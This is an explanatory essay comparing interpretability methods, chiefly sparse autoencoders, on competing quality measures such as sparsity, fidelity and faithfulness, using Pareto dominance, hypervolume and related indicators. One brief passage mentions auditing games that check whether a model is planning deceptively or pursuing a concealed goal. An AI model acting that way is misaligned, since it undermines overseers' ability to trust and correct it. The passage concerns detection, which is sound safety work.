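# Comparing interpretability methods on several competing measures of quality

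## What do interpretability methods produce, and in what ways can one be better than another?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Its methods analyze the numbers the network computes between input and output, and each method produces an object that a person can examine: a dictionary of concepts, a detector for one concept, a direction that shifts the network's behaviour, or a diagram of the parts of the network that produce one ability. Researchers judge these objects on several qualities. A dictionary of concepts, for instance, should be brief, accurate, readable and useful for some practical task. Improving one quality often worsens another, so comparing methods is a problem in multi-objective optimization, the branch of mathematics that deals with options scored on more than one scale.

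### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and many interpretability methods work on activations taken from it.

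Early researchers tried to understand networks one neuron (one unit of the network) at a time. A neuron that fired only on the word "blue" would be easy to understand, but many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It has too few neurons to give each concept its own, but it can give each one a direction in the space of activations, which has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. A direction that the model uses for a concept is called a feature.

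This picture is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that neurons can mix concepts even in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own, and that some concepts do not seem to lie along straight directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of latents $f$, and its decoder turns the latents back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

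$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the latents to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the fixed direction belonging to one latent, so the output is a sum of the few directions whose latents are active. There are many more latents than entries in the activation. In *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), an open collection of SAEs, the SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B have about 32,000 latents, sixteen times the length of the activation, and at most 50 or 100 are active on a token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a similar release from Google, uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for what the model itself may contain. The distinction matters because a latent may not match a feature.

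In the original design, training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' sizes, or L1, multiplied by a chosen constant, $\lambda$. Researchers want to minimize L0, the number of nonzero latents, but that count stays the same under small changes to the weights, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize L1 instead. Designers usually also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving all its latents and doubling all its directions, without reducing the number of nonzero latents.

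For example, three latents could have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with the same directions as encoder weights and a decoder bias of zero. Multiplying the activation (4, 4) by the encoder weights gives 4, 4 and 5.6. With encoder biases of −4, −4 and 0, the latents are (0, 0, 5.6), so one latent is active and L0 is 1. The reconstruction is 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 4.48), and the squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. With biases of 0, 0 and −5.6, the latents are (4, 4, 0), so L0 is 2 and the reconstruction is exact.

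| Active latents | L0 | Squared error | L1 | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) alone | 1 | 0.64 | 5.6 | 1.20 | 3.44 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The exact version has the smaller loss at the lower setting of $\lambda$, and the sparse version has the smaller loss at the higher setting. A researcher who trains SAEs at several settings of $\lambda$ therefore gets results ranging from sparse and less accurate to dense and more accurate. The L0 reported for a real SAE is an average over many tokens.

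The L1 penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage, which lowers the value of a latent even when its concept is plainly present. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, for example, the sparse version can lower its loss from 3.44 to about 3.38 by setting its latent to 5.35 instead of 5.6, the value that fits best.

### The main designs

Much of the work on SAEs since then has gone into improving how the active latents are chosen. The original ReLU SAE, named after the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, relies on the L1 penalty. Gated SAEs split the encoder into one part that decides whether a latent fires and another that estimates how strongly, which reduces shrinkage. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and zero everything below it. Their loss penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because the true gradient of L0 is zero almost everywhere. TopK SAEs keep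 the *k* largest latents for each token and need no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of *k* latents per token across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss so that each of several nested sub-dictionaries of latents (say the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and then all of them) must reconstruct the input on its own. This encourages the SAE to put common, general concepts in the early latents, because the smallest sub-dictionary contains only those latents (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*).

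Matching Pursuit SAEs replace the usual encoder with a procedure that chooses latents one at a time. At each step, the method described in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects the latent whose direction best fits the unexplained part of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. For the activation (4, 4), it would first choose (0.6, 0.8), leaving a remainder of (0.64, −0.48), and then (1, 0), leaving (0, −0.48). Because the procedure never revises a choice, these two latents leave a squared error of 0.23, while the best pair would leave none. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with TopK, which chooses all its latents at once.

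### Probes, steering vectors and circuits

SAEs compete with simpler tools such as probes. A probe is a classifier, often a linear one, trained on activations with labels, such as toxic and harmless text. It takes little compute to train and targets a chosen concept directly, but it can find only concepts that someone thought to label. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised tools like probes when the concept is known in advance, and see SAEs as naturally suited to exploring which concepts are present.

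A steering vector is a direction $d$ that changes what the model does when someone adds it to an activation $h$ during a run:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the associated concept or behaviour and a negative one suppresses it. The direction $d$ can be the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, or the decoder direction of one SAE latent.

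A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. The components may be attention heads (which move information between tokens), whole layers, or SAE latents. In the induction circuit, a standard example, two attention heads work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt.

One main use of such objects in safety research is detecting a known property of a text or of the model's state. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, includes a toxicity classifier that works from a small set of latents. Another is changing behaviour. When a Qwen model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt, the Qwen Team found a strongly active Chinese-language latent and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang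 and colleagues (2026) used a latent's direction to push models towards refusing requests.

The remaining use is finding hidden behaviour when nobody knows beforehand what to look for. McDougall and colleagues list auditing games among the open problems. In these exercises, investigators examine a model to find out whether it is planning deceptively or pursuing a concealed goal. An SAE should have its clearest advantage over a probe here, because training an SAE doesn't require choosing in advance which concepts to look for.

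### The qualities that compete

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, groups its measures under four capabilities: detecting concepts, being interpretable, reconstructing activations and keeping independent concepts apart. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions that also apply to circuits, probes and steering vectors. One is stability, meaning that a repeat with another random seed should give the same findings. Seven qualities come up repeatedly in comparisons of methods.

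| Quality | The question | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | How few parts does the explanation use? | Active latents per token; connections in a circuit |
| Fidelity | How closely does it reproduce the activations or the model's predictions? | The squared error of an SAE |
| Understandability | Can a reader tell what each part stands for? | A description of a latent that predicts where it fires |
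| Separation of concepts | Does each part carry one concept and leave the others alone? | Moving Paris to Japan in the model's answers while its language stays French |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect the computation behind the behaviour? | Disabling a circuit's components removes the behaviour |
| Usefulness | Does it help with a task that someone needs done? | Catching toxic text; correcting a fault |
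| Cost | How much computing, data and labour does it take? | SAEs for every layer against a single probe |

Fidelity and faithfulness are easy to confuse. An SAE has high fidelity but low faithfulness if it reproduces an activation almost perfectly as a sum of directions that the model never uses. Methods also differ in cost, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive set of good SAEs is still expensive compared with probes and steering vectors.

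Feature absorption shows how improving one quality can worsen another. Suppose a model has one feature for "this token starts with S" and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions $s$ and $t$ of length 1. The activation for the token "short" is $s + t$. An SAE with one latent for each feature fires both, for an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2. If the "short" latent's direction is tilted to point along $s + t$, that latent can reconstruct the whole activation without the "starts with S" latent, with an L0 of 1, an L1 of about 1.41 and no error. Training favours the tilted version because its loss is lower.

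The "starts with S" latent, meanwhile, no longer fires on "short". Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent of this kind that might fire on 95% of the tokens starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Sparsity has improved and fidelity has not suffered, but anyone who uses the latent as a detector will now miss some tokens that start with S, and the latent's most active examples would not reveal these misses.

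Better reconstruction can have drawbacks too. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared five designs on the small model GPT-2 and found that Matching Pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions at an L0 of about 32 but also the most duplicated latents. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary SAE of infinite width. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

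### The standard plot

Despite such cases, most proposals for better SAEs rest on a single plot of fidelity against L0, which shows the best reconstruction each design reaches at each level of sparsity. There are good practical reasons for this. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, whereas fidelity and L0 are easy to compute and need no labels or human judges. They are also close to what SAE training optimises.

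Researchers still use the plot regularly. In 2026, He and colleagues released SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, trained at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 with L0 targets of 80 and 160, and plotted two measures of fidelity against L0. McDougall and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, then begin their evaluation with the same kind of plot. *Qwen-Scope* is a partial exception, since the Qwen Team lists the width and L0 of each SAE but makes its case mainly through applications.

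Karvonen and colleagues regard the curve as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. The absorbed "short" latent appears as an improvement on the plot because it lowers L0 without reducing fidelity.

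## When does one method beat another if there are several measures?

One method clearly beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This is called dominance, and it holds however much weight a reader gives each measure. In most real comparisons, one method is better on some measures and worse on others, so the verdict depends on which measures the reader considers more important.

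### Dominance and the frontier

Dominance is easiest to define if lower is better on every measure. L0 already has that form, and fidelity can be expressed as unexplained variance, which is 1 minus explained variance. Each result is then a list of scores, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$, and $c$ dominates $c'$ if

$$c_i \le c'_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad c_j < c'_j \ \text{ for at least one } j.$$

An SAE with an L0 of 60 and an unexplained variance of 0.17 dominates one with an L0 of 60 and an unexplained variance of 0.20. But it is incomparable with an SAE that has an L0 of 20 and an unexplained variance of 0.30. That SAE is sparser but less accurate, so neither dominates the other. Dominance therefore gives only a partial ordering, as *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) points out, and there is usually no single best result.

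The results that no other result dominates form the frontier. A researcher can discard everything else without stating any preference, because each discarded result has an alternative that is at least as good on every measure. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) used this approach to choose models that predict from tables of data. They minimised prediction error and three measures of complexity: how many input columns the model uses, how many pairs of columns interact, and how many columns have effects that change direction. Their procedure returns a set of models with different trade-offs, and the user picks one.

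### Comparing two frontiers

Each SAE design gives a series of results at different levels of sparsity, so comparing two designs means comparing two frontiers. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) call one frontier better than another if it covers the other and the two are not identical. A frontier covers another if, for every result on the other, it has a result at least as good on all measures. If neither covers the other, the frontiers are incomparable, and on a plot of two measures they typically cross.

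Suppose researchers train two designs, A and B, at three levels of sparsity each.

| L0 | Unexplained variance of A | Unexplained variance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 160 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

A's result dominates B's at L0 values of 20 and 160, but B's dominates A's at 60. Neither design covers the other. The joint frontier of all six results consists of A's results at 20 and 160 and B's result at 60.

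A claim that one design beats another should therefore state the range of L0 it covers. A would clearly win if we tested only very sparse SAEs, but B would if we tested only SAEs with an L0 around 60. The range matters for real SAEs too. Karvonen and colleagues found clear gaps in fidelity between designs below an L0 of 100, but most of the gaps nearly disappeared between 100 and 500.

### More measures, fewer winners

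Dominance becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. If two results are equally likely to be better on each of $m$ independent measures, one dominates the other with probability $2 \times 1/2^m = 1/2^{m-1}$. That is 1/2 for two measures, 1/4 for three, and 1/128 for eight, the number of metrics in *SAEBench*.

In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) tested how the number of measures affects the share of undominated solutions, using artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5% of the solutions were undominated with two measures, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

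A frontier can also fill up when there are many results to compare. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the expected number of undominated points among $n$ random ones, for a fixed number of measures $d$ and a large $n$, as approximately

$$\frac{(\log n)^{d-1}}{(d-1)!}.$$

The approximation is poor for small collections, but the exact average is easy to compute. Of 200 random results, roughly the number of SAEs in *SAEBench*, on average about 6 would be undominated with two independent measures, 18 with three and 150 with eight. With about 15 measures, only about one of the 200 would still be dominated, according to Ilienko and Jin's analysis.

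Real measures are not independent. Allmendinger and colleagues note that dominance is more common when measures tend to rise and fall together, and less common when they conflict. Several measures of how well an SAE separates concepts may therefore leave fewer undominated methods than these figures suggest, while sparsity and fidelity, which conflict, may leave more.

Exact ties aside, adding a measure can also make a dominated result undominated, but never the reverse. A researcher whose method is dominated on the standard plot can therefore always get it onto the frontier by adding a measure on which it does well. The added measure may be important, as feature absorption is, but being undominated on a long list of measures is weak evidence of quality.

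### Hypervolume

Researchers who want a ranking even when frontiers cross often reduce each frontier to one number. The most popular choice is hypervolume, the size of the region that a frontier dominates, up to a chosen reference point. Each result $p$ dominates a box that stretches from $p$ to the reference point $r$, and the hypervolume of a frontier $S$ is the volume of all its boxes together, with overlaps counted once:

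$$H(S) = \text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{p \in S} [p, r]\Big)$$

With two measures, this is an area under a staircase. For A and B, we use a reference point with an L0 of 200 and an unexplained variance of 0.40. Between L0 values of 20 and 60, A's best result is 0.30, so its strip is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 high and 40 wide, with an area of 4. We calculate the areas of the other strips in the same way.

| Range of L0 | Width | Height of A | Height of B | Area of A | Area of B |
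|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 60 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 60 to 160 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| 160 to 200 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Total | | | | 35.2 | 36.2 |

B wins on a linear scale because its advantage lies in the widest strip. But L0 can also be measured on a logarithmic scale, where halving it from 40 to 20 counts as much as halving it from 200 to 100. With natural logarithms, the three widths are 1.099, 0.981 and 0.223, so the strip where A has its largest lead is now the widest. A wins, with an area of 0.369 to B's 0.352.

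Taking the logarithm of L0 preserves its order, so no dominance relation has changed. The result changed only because the two scales weight improvements at low and high L0 differently. Because the result depends on the scale, a paper that reports a hypervolume without giving its scale is leaving out part of the result.

Karl and colleagues recommend converting all measures to a range from 0 to 1 before comparing algorithms, and complain that most machine-learning papers either ignore the problem of scale or solve it ad hoc. Rescaling matters for indicators that add distances along different axes, but it can't settle this case, because we would still have to choose between L0 and its logarithm. Dividing L0 by 200 and unexplained variance by 0.40 divides both areas by 80, giving 0.440 for A and 0.453 for B, so B still wins.

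### The choice of reference point

Moving the reference point can also reverse the ranking. If its L0 rises from 200 to 400, the last strip widens from 40 to 240. A's fidelity is 0.01 higher throughout that strip, and the totals become 91.2 for A and 90.2 for B. The two designs tie when the reference L0 is 300. Above that, A wins because its small lead in fidelity is multiplied by the width of a range of L0 in which nobody trained an SAE.

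A reference point that is too close causes a different problem. If the limit on unexplained variance falls from 0.40 to 0.32, B's sparsest result, at 0.34, is outside the region and no longer counts. B's lead still grows from 1.0 to 1.8, because A gets less credit for doing well at an L0 of 20.

According to *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026), every point on the true frontier should dominate the reference point, so that the true frontier gets the highest possible score. This requirement is sensible, but many reference points meet it, including some that lead to different rankings of A and B.

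*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a more specific rule to set the reference point. For each measure, it takes the worst value among the undominated results and adds a tenth of the range between the best and worst. For the joint frontier of A and B, that gives an L0 of 174 and an unexplained variance of 0.318. B then wins by 17.4 to 15.3, and also wins if the rule is applied to the logarithm of L0. A fixed rule prevents researchers from choosing a reference point after seeing which method wins, but the resulting point is not necessarily correct.

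In *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, Li, Chen and Yao (2020) reviewed 95 software engineering studies and found several conventions. Some studies used the worst value seen in any run, which can give too much weight to results at the ends of the frontier. Another study used the worst values on the frontier itself, which can mean the end results contribute nothing.

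### What one number per frontier can establish

A strong advantage of hypervolume is that if one frontier covers another, its hypervolume is always higher, provided the reference point is far enough away. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020) report in *The Hypervolume Indicator* that only indicators based on hypervolume guarantee this. They see hypervolume's main drawback as the amount of computation it needs, which rises steeply with the number of measures.

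A higher hypervolume does not guarantee that one frontier covers the other, because the two may cross. B's 36.2 against A's 35.2 therefore shows that A does not cover B, but not whether B covers A. Zitzler and colleagues call the method with the higher score "not worse".

Zitzler and colleagues also proved that the same limit applies to any finite list of scores calculated for each frontier separately, such as one score for accuracy and another for the spread of the results. Whichever scores we choose and whatever rule we use to interpret them, we can't correctly determine from them, for every pair of frontiers, whether one is better than the other.

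The proof compares two sizes of infinity. On a plot of two measures, no point on a downward-sloping line dominates another, so any set of points on the line could be a frontier. A rule that was always right would have to give different scores to any two of these sets. But there are more sets than finite lists of real numbers, so some sets must share the same scores.

This version of the theorem puts no limit on the number of points in a frontier, whereas an SAE frontier might have six or ten. Zitzler and colleagues show that if the number of points is capped, a single score can work in principle, made by interleaving the digits of all the coordinates into one long number. That number would be useless as a measure of quality, because its size doesn't reflect how much better one frontier is than another.

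A second theorem, more relevant to practice, concerns scores that work like ordinary quality scores, where one result is at least as good as another exactly when all its scores are at least as high. Even comparing single results then requires at least as many scores as measures. For example, seven competing measures can't be reduced to three summary scores without losing some information about which results dominate others.

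### The epsilon indicator

An indicator that looks at two frontiers together avoids these limits. The epsilon indicator gives the factor by which one frontier falls short of another in the worst case. For measures that are positive and better when lower, Zitzler and colleagues define it as

$$I_\varepsilon(A, B) = \max_{b \in B}\ \min_{a \in A}\ \max_i\ \frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

The calculation pairs each result $b$ in B with the result in A that comes closest to matching it, based on the measure where each candidate falls furthest short of $b$. The indicator is the largest of these shortfalls. If $I_\varepsilon(A, B)$ is 1 or less, A matches or beats everything in B. A is therefore better than B exactly when $I_\varepsilon(A, B) \le 1$ and $I_\varepsilon(B, A) > 1$.

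In the example, A does at least as well as B at L0s of 20 and 160. At an L0 of 60, A's unexplained variance is 0.20 and B's is 0.17, a ratio of 1.18. None of A's other results comes closer to that result of B's, so $I_\varepsilon(A, B)$ is 1.18. B's largest shortfall against A is at an L0 of 20, where the ratio is 0.34 to 0.30, so $I_\varepsilon(B, A)$ is 1.13. Both values are above 1, which correctly indicates that neither design covers the other. This conclusion depends only on dominance, so it holds under any change of scale that keeps results in the same order.

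The sizes of the two numbers are less informative. *Heuristic Rectangle Splitting* (2017) says that hypervolume gives an average-case view of a frontier and an epsilon indicator gives a worst-case view. *Dominance Move* (2017) illustrates how much a worst-case view can miss with an example in which one result is better than another on nine of ten measures and worse on the tenth. An additive version of the indicator, which uses differences instead of ratios, gives the same value in both directions for this pair because it counts only the largest gap.

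Pairwise comparison is also harder to report, because seven SAE designs have seven hypervolumes but 42 epsilon values, one for each ordered pair. Zitzler and colleagues still recommend it for general claims that one frontier is better than another. A paper on SAEs could use pairwise comparison to check whether one design covers another, then give hypervolumes to show the size of the difference. Both calculations treat the scores as exact, but random error alone can make two nearly equal frontiers cross.

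### Weighted sums

A researcher who needs one SAE, and not a whole frontier, has to choose a point on it. The most familiar method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measure by a weight and picks the result with the lowest total:

$$\text{total} = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_m c_m$$

If all the weights are positive, the winner is always undominated, but some undominated results can't win under any weights. For example, three results might score (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two measures where lower is better. With weights of $w$ and $1 - w$, their totals are $1 - w$, 0.6 and $w$. At least one of $w$ and $1 - w$ is always 0.5 or less, so the middle result never wins, even though nothing dominates it and it may be the compromise most users would want.

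This happens because the frontier has a dent at the middle result. The straight line between the two extreme results passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the middle result lies on the worse side of it. Karl and colleagues note that no choice of weights can select a result in such a dent.

The original SAE loss is a weighted sum of squared error and L1, so training at many values of $\lambda$ could still miss worthwhile compromises between the two. We can't infer from this how often that happens in practice, because training does not find the exact minimum and the standard plot shows L0 instead of L1.

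One alternative is the Chebyshev score, which is a result's largest weighted gap from the best value available on each measure. In the example, the best value on both measures is 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the middle result scores 0.3 and the extremes score 0.5, so the middle result wins. Any undominated result can win under some choice of weights. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) shows that hypervolume can be rewritten using a transformed Chebyshev score. Hypervolume therefore also weighs the measures, but it does so through the scale and the reference point, where readers are less likely to notice.

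### Thresholds

A user can also choose a method by setting a limit on every measure but one and optimising the remaining one. For example, if L0 must be at most 60, B has the lowest unexplained variance, at 0.17. A wins with 0.30 if the limit is 30, and with 0.12 if the limit is 160.

Comparing SAEs at a fixed L0 on the standard plot is one use of a threshold, and TopK SAEs build this limit into their design. Thresholds can find results in dents in the Pareto front that weighted sums miss. They also suit cases with a real requirement, such as a detector that must keep its false alarm rate below a certain level. However, a limit of 60 excludes an SAE with an L0 of 61, no matter how accurate it is, and Karl and colleagues warn that sensible limits are hard to choose without knowing the application.

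A comparison that ignores a real requirement can favor the wrong option. Li and colleagues describe two sets of software tests, scored on how much of a program they cover and how much they cost to run. The second set did better on eight commonly used indicators, including hypervolume (0.77, against 0.43 for the first set) and an epsilon indicator. But a developer who insists on covering the whole program would choose from the first set, which achieves full coverage at a cost of 450 instead of 500. The second set scored well because of its low-cost, incomplete tests, which this developer would never use.

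### The dispute over a single total

Whether a benchmark should combine its metrics into one score therefore depends partly on who should choose the weights. Karvonen and colleagues decline to do this for *SAEBench* because users have different priorities, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs. They also found no single best L0. Low values often helped people understand the latents, while higher values improved reconstruction and reduced absorption.

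Equal weights would still favor the qualities that a benchmark suite tests most often. Four of the eight *SAEBench* metrics test how well an SAE separates concepts, and only one tests whether its latents are understandable, so a plain average would count separation four times as heavily as understandability. Some steering benchmarks instead use a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is very low.

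One argument for combining the measures into an explicit total is that anyone who picks a method weighs them anyway. A team that can use only one SAE has to pick a single point on the frontier, and its choice implies that some losses were worth accepting for some gains. Zitzler and colleagues make a similar point about comparisons in general, arguing that any conclusion beyond dominance requires assumptions about the user's preferences and holds only if those preferences apply. Karvonen and colleagues also weigh measures when they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance across their metrics. An explicit total would at least let readers see the weights and dispute them.

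The reply is right about choosing a method, but it does not show that benchmark designers should choose for everyone. Someone auditing a model and someone building a toxicity filter can reasonably want different SAEs, and neither could tell from a single published total which one suits them. Choosing between actual options is also often easier than setting weights in advance. For this reason, Karl and colleagues favour finding the frontier first, which lets experts see the available trade-offs before they commit to one.

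A compromise is to report which weights favour which method. Suppose a user choosing between A and B will accept a certain maximum increase in unexplained variance for each active latent removed. If that maximum is below 0.0005, the best choice is A's SAE with an L0 of 160. Between 0.0005 and 0.00325, it is B's SAE with an L0 of 60. Above 0.00325, it is A's SAE with an L0 of 20. The user only needs to know which of these three ranges their maximum falls in.

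## Which quantities should the axes measure?

The axes of a comparison should measure what the user of an explanation needs, but the standard plot shows quantities that are easy to compute. Researchers use several measures of fidelity, and an SAE can look nearly perfect on one and poor on another. The sparsity axis shows L0, which counts active latents but doesn't reflect how many latents the SAE has in total, how strongly they fire or how hard each one is to understand.

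### Squared error and explained variance

Squared error is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction. It depends on the scale of the activations, so the same error could be tiny in one layer and huge in another. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

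Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations. Squared error and explained variance both count an error the same in every direction, regardless of how the model uses that direction. Suppose a model produces two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have an L0 of 1 and a total squared error of 0.25. If later layers read only the first coordinate, the first SAE halves the value they read from the first activation, while the second SAE changes nothing they read. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves formally that such pairs of SAEs exist.

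Explained variance is also misleading when one direction dominates the activations. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries and at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies elsewhere. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

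$$\text{unexplained variance elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained variance}}{1 - w}.$$

In GPT-2, where $w$ is 0.97, the SAEs left about 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, which is about 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

SAEs trained on the same activations have the same $w$, so the correction doesn't change their ranking and only shows how large the errors are. Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable, because a higher score may come entirely from a larger $w$.

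### Loss recovered and KL divergence

The other common measures test what happens to the model's predictions. Researchers splice the SAE into the model, replacing each activation with its reconstruction during a run, and measure the prediction loss. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define loss recovered as

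$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. If the original loss is 2.0, the zero-ablation loss is 12 and the spliced loss is 2.3, the score is 1 − 0.3/10 = 0.97. That looks close to perfect, but a rise of 0.3 in the loss means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about a quarter, from 13.5% to 10%.

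The score is high because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. At a site where zeroing raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would score 0.85. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on loss recovered. But with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

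Gao and colleagues prefer this compute equivalent. It makes small increases in loss look large, because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows. Reporting the original and spliced losses side by side avoids both distortions.

Prediction loss considers only the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the model's whole distribution over next tokens before splicing, $p$, with the distribution after it, $q$:

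$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 to the correct token and 0.4 and 0.1 to two others. If splicing in the SAE's reconstruction swaps the last two, the loss on this token stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.42. But KL divergence is still an average over ordinary text. If an SAE ruined the predictions on one token in 10,000, with a divergence of 5 there, the average would rise by only 0.0005, so a rare behaviour could vanish from the reconstruction without visibly changing the score.

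| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Activations | Their scale; which directions the model uses |
| Explained variance | Activations, relative to their average | Which directions the model uses; errors outside a dominant direction |
| Loss recovered | Probability of the actual next token | Changes to other tokens; how weak the zero baseline is |
| KL divergence | All next-token probabilities | Rare cases, which the average hides |

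The choice of measure can affect comparisons between designs. Gao and colleagues found that squared error and KL divergence moved together when only an SAE's width changed. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than other designs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, report squared error alone because it ranked 610 SAEs almost exactly as explained variance and cosine similarity did. All three measures compare activations, so their agreement does not show that a measure based on predictions would give the same ranking.

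### What L0 leaves out

L0 counts every active latent equally, whether it barely fires or dominates the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang therefore also report effective sparsity, the number of latents needed, starting from the strongest, to reach a set share of the total activation. If six latents have values of 10, 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, L0 is 6, while effective sparsity is 4 for a 95% share and 2 for a 75% share.

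The sizes of latent values can also affect which latents an SAE learns. Suppose the dominant part of a model activation is (10, 0). An SAE can represent it with one latent of value 10 along (1, 0), or with two latents of value 8.33 along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), whose vertical parts cancel. Both representations are exact, and if both fit within the limit on active latents, TopK training has no penalty that favours either. The latent values add up to 10 in the first and 16.7 in the second, so a small L1 penalty favours the first.

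Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. L0 stayed near 64, and unexplained variance outside the dominant direction stayed near 14%. But among the 50 latents whose removal hurt predictions most, the share with a close match in another training run rose from 6% to 95%. Two SAEs at almost the same point on the standard plot can therefore differ greatly in how reproducible their most important latents are.

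L0 also counts a latent that mixes several concepts as one latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, propose a third axis for this. For $m$ latents with directions $d_i$ and true concepts with directions $v_\ell$, they define polysemanticity as

$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that points along one concept contributes 0 to the sum. The tilted "short" latent from the earlier feature absorption example lies halfway between two perpendicular concepts, so it contributes 0.5.

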